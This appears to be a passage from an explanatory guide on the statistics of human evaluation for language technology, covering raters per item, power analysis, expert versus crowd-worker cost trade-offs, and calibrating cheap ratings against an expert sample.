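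When the target was the majority label, Pandita and colleagues usually needed only one rater per item to tell which model matched it more often. Measuring how often a model matches it takes more raters. If 80% of people would choose the most common label for every item, a model that always gave that label would match a single rater 80% of the time, a majority of three 90% of the time and a majority of eleven 99% of the time. The tweets with twelve categories needed 100 raters because the most common answer accounted for only about 27% of responses, so a small group would often pick a different one.

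Measuring how much people disagree about an item always takes several raters. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, the standard error of the measured share is 28 percentage points with three raters, 15 with ten and 5 with a hundred. Scoring individual items accurately also takes many raters. Riley and colleagues cite earlier work with crowd workers that needed at least 15 ratings for each translation. Researchers who use human scores to test an LLM judge item by item also need many raters per item, even if they never publish a ranking.

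Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, give similar advice for a general audience. They recommend more items when the goal is to find the majority vote, and more raters per item when the goal is to capture the range of opinion. They compare the choice to asking 1,000 diners about one meal each or asking 20 diners to try the same 50 meals. The second plan describes each dish better, but it relies on the tastes of only 20 people to judge whether the public likes the restaurant.

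The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* and by Homan and colleagues leave out this last problem, because they treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who had rated what. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the analysis allowed for this, the number of ratings needed to compare two models' accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For several other measures, the number doubled or also rose fivefold. The totals in the earlier papers are therefore probably too small for ordinary studies, in which each rater judges many items.

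### Calculating the size before the study

A power analysis estimates how often a planned study would detect a difference of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) helped introduce the method to language technology with an example in which 65% of people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A and each participant votes once.

With 100 participants, the result is significant at the usual 5% level if at least 61 choose B. If the true share who prefer B is 65%, this happens a little over 80% of the time, which meets the conventional minimum of 80% for a study's power. With 25 participants, at least 18 must choose B, which happens only about 30% of the time. Every significant result in B's favour from the smaller study also overstates the true preference of 65%, because 18 out of 25 is already 72%.

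For more complicated designs, a computer can simulate thousands of studies with assumed variances and count the significant results. The variance formula gives a quick approximation, since a study has 80% power to detect a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. In the 600-rating example with one rater per pair, this is 0.22 points with thirty raters and 0.53 with three. The figure for three raters is too low, because three people give only a rough estimate of how much raters vary. A test that allows for this requires a difference of 4.3 estimated standard errors for significance, instead of the usual 1.96.

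Card and colleagues estimated realistic variances from several large sets of ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, their more variable setting has standard deviations of 0.11 for raters' leanings, 0.14 for items and 0.26 for single scores. They found that a study with three workers rating 100 items each, the most common design in the papers they surveyed, could detect only differences of about 0.2 or more, which is 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

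The formula gives almost the same answer and shows where the error comes from:

| Design, everyone rates everything | Standard error | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 100 items | 0.068 | 0.19 |
| 3 workers, 1,000 items | 0.064 | 0.18 |
| 10 workers, 100 items | 0.039 | 0.11 |

Using ten times as many items barely helps, because the workers' leanings already make up 86% of the error variance. More items can help a lot where raters' leanings are weaker. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), which compared summarisation systems, going from 100 to 500 summaries raised the statistical power to detect small differences from about 20% to 50%.

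The hard part is guessing the variances and the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers can get the variances from a pilot study or from someone else's raw ratings that show who gave each one. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers judged explanations of single units in a neural network. The paper plotted error against cost before its main study, and chose two raters per input and 90 inputs per unit based on that plot and its budget.

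### Three experts or thirty cheap raters

So far the calculations have assumed that every rater measures the right thing, at least on average. Dropping that assumption takes one more quantity.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the intended quality and the score that an item would get from an unlimited number of raters of one kind. A real panel has only k raters per item, and its pooled label has reliability R_k, which follows from the Spearman–Brown formula. The pooled label correlates with the unlimited panel's score at √R_k. If the raters' random errors are unrelated to the intended quality, the correlation of the pooled label with that quality is

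ρ × √R_k

Because R_k can't exceed 1, the result can't exceed ρ. If SummEval's experts are right about quality, its crowd workers are the extreme case. Their R_k was 0.83 for coherence, but their ρ was close to zero.

Suppose an expert charges $6 to rate an item and a crowd worker charges $0.60. One expert's score has a reliability of 0.5, one worker's has 0.2, and ρ is 0.9 for the experts. Three experts cost $18 per item and have a pooled reliability of 0.75, so their correlation with the intended quality is 0.9 × √0.75 = 0.78. The table shows what the workers can achieve for different values of their own ρ.

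| Workers per item | Cost per item | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.80 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 10 | $6 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 30 | $18 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 100 | $60 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | – | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If the workers have the same ρ as the experts, they are the better choice, because twelve of them match the three experts for $7.20 per item instead of $18. For the same $18, workers do better than the experts whenever their ρ is above 0.83. With a ρ of 0.8, it takes 75 workers, at $45 per item, to match the experts. With a ρ of 0.6, no number of workers is enough.

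The price ratio also matters. At the prices Eberhart and colleagues paid, three experts cost about as much as ten workers. In this example, the experts would do slightly better (0.78 versus 0.76) even if both groups had a ρ of 0.9.

The cheap raters may even have the higher ρ, and so be more accurate as well, for example when a study is about what the public enjoys reading. Estimating ρ requires an outside standard, such as planted errors or later outcomes.

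A low ρ can also distort a comparison between two systems. If system A is 0.1 points more accurate, but every worker rates system B 0.3 points too high because of its prose, a large enough study will show B ahead by 0.2 points with high confidence. The variance formula doesn't include this error.

### Calibrating cheap ratings on an expert sample

A mixed design can correct such an error without paying experts to read everything. Students rate all the items, and experts rate a random sample of them. Suppose the students give 1,000 summaries an average accuracy score of 5.4. On a random sample of 100, the students' scores average 5.5 and the experts' 4.7. The students are therefore about 0.8 too generous, and the corrected average for all the summaries is 5.4 − 0.8 = 4.6. Correcting each system's scores separately also removes any favouritism the students show towards one system.

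The correction works on average however poor the students are, but its precision depends on r, the correlation between the students' and experts' ratings of the same items. If experts rate n of the N items and the researcher gives the student ratings the best weight, the result is as precise as

n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

ratings by experts alone. At $6 for an expert rating and $0.60 for a student rating, the design above costs $1,200, which would otherwise buy 200 expert ratings.

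| Correlation r | The mixed design is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 369 expert ratings |
| 0.8 | 236 |
| 0.5 | 129 |
| 0.3 | 109 |

The mixed design is therefore worthwhile only if r is above about 0.75. Dividing the money better between experts and students lowers this threshold. When r is 0.8, for example, 140 expert ratings and 600 student ratings cost the same $1,200 and are worth 275 expert ratings. But at this price ratio, no division makes the mixed design worthwhile if r is below about 0.57.

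That condition is hard to meet, because noise in either group's ratings lowers r. If one expert's score has a reliability of 0.5 and one student's has 0.2, r can't exceed √(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.32, even if both groups have the same idea of quality. Having several students rate each item raises r but costs more.

Early attempts to reduce the number of human judgements needed produced modest savings. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) combined human judgements with automatic scores rather than student ratings. On news summaries, 100 human judgements combined with automatic scores were about as informative as 106 human judgements alone. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues put the overall saving at 7–13%.

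Statisticians have since developed the idea under the name *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a small set of trusted labels with many cheap predictions. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to several cheap sources and works out how to divide a fixed budget among them. The cheap source is usually a language model, but the same calculations apply when it is a group of students.

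*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) covers any pair of a cheap, weak rater and an expensive, strong one, and derives rules for choosing which items to send to the strong one. The savings depend on how large the weak rater's errors are, how much the strong rater's scores vary, and whether the errors are concentrated in certain items. If students rate short code changes reliably but long ones poorly, experts should rate more of the long ones.

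The selection must still involve chance, and the analysis must account for each item's probability of being selected. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides the correction from each labelled item by that probability. If experts see half of the long changes and a tenth of the short ones, each correction is multiplied by two for a long change and by ten for a short one. Sending experts only the items on which students disagree would break this rule, because items on which all the students made the same mistake could never be selected.

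Calibration makes the students' average match the experts' average, so it can't remove errors that the experts share. It also doesn't remove the variance due to the choice of expert. If one expert rates the whole calibration sample, that expert's bias affects the corrected score of every item. Having four experts rate 25 items each costs the same as having one rate 100, and it cuts that variance to a quarter.
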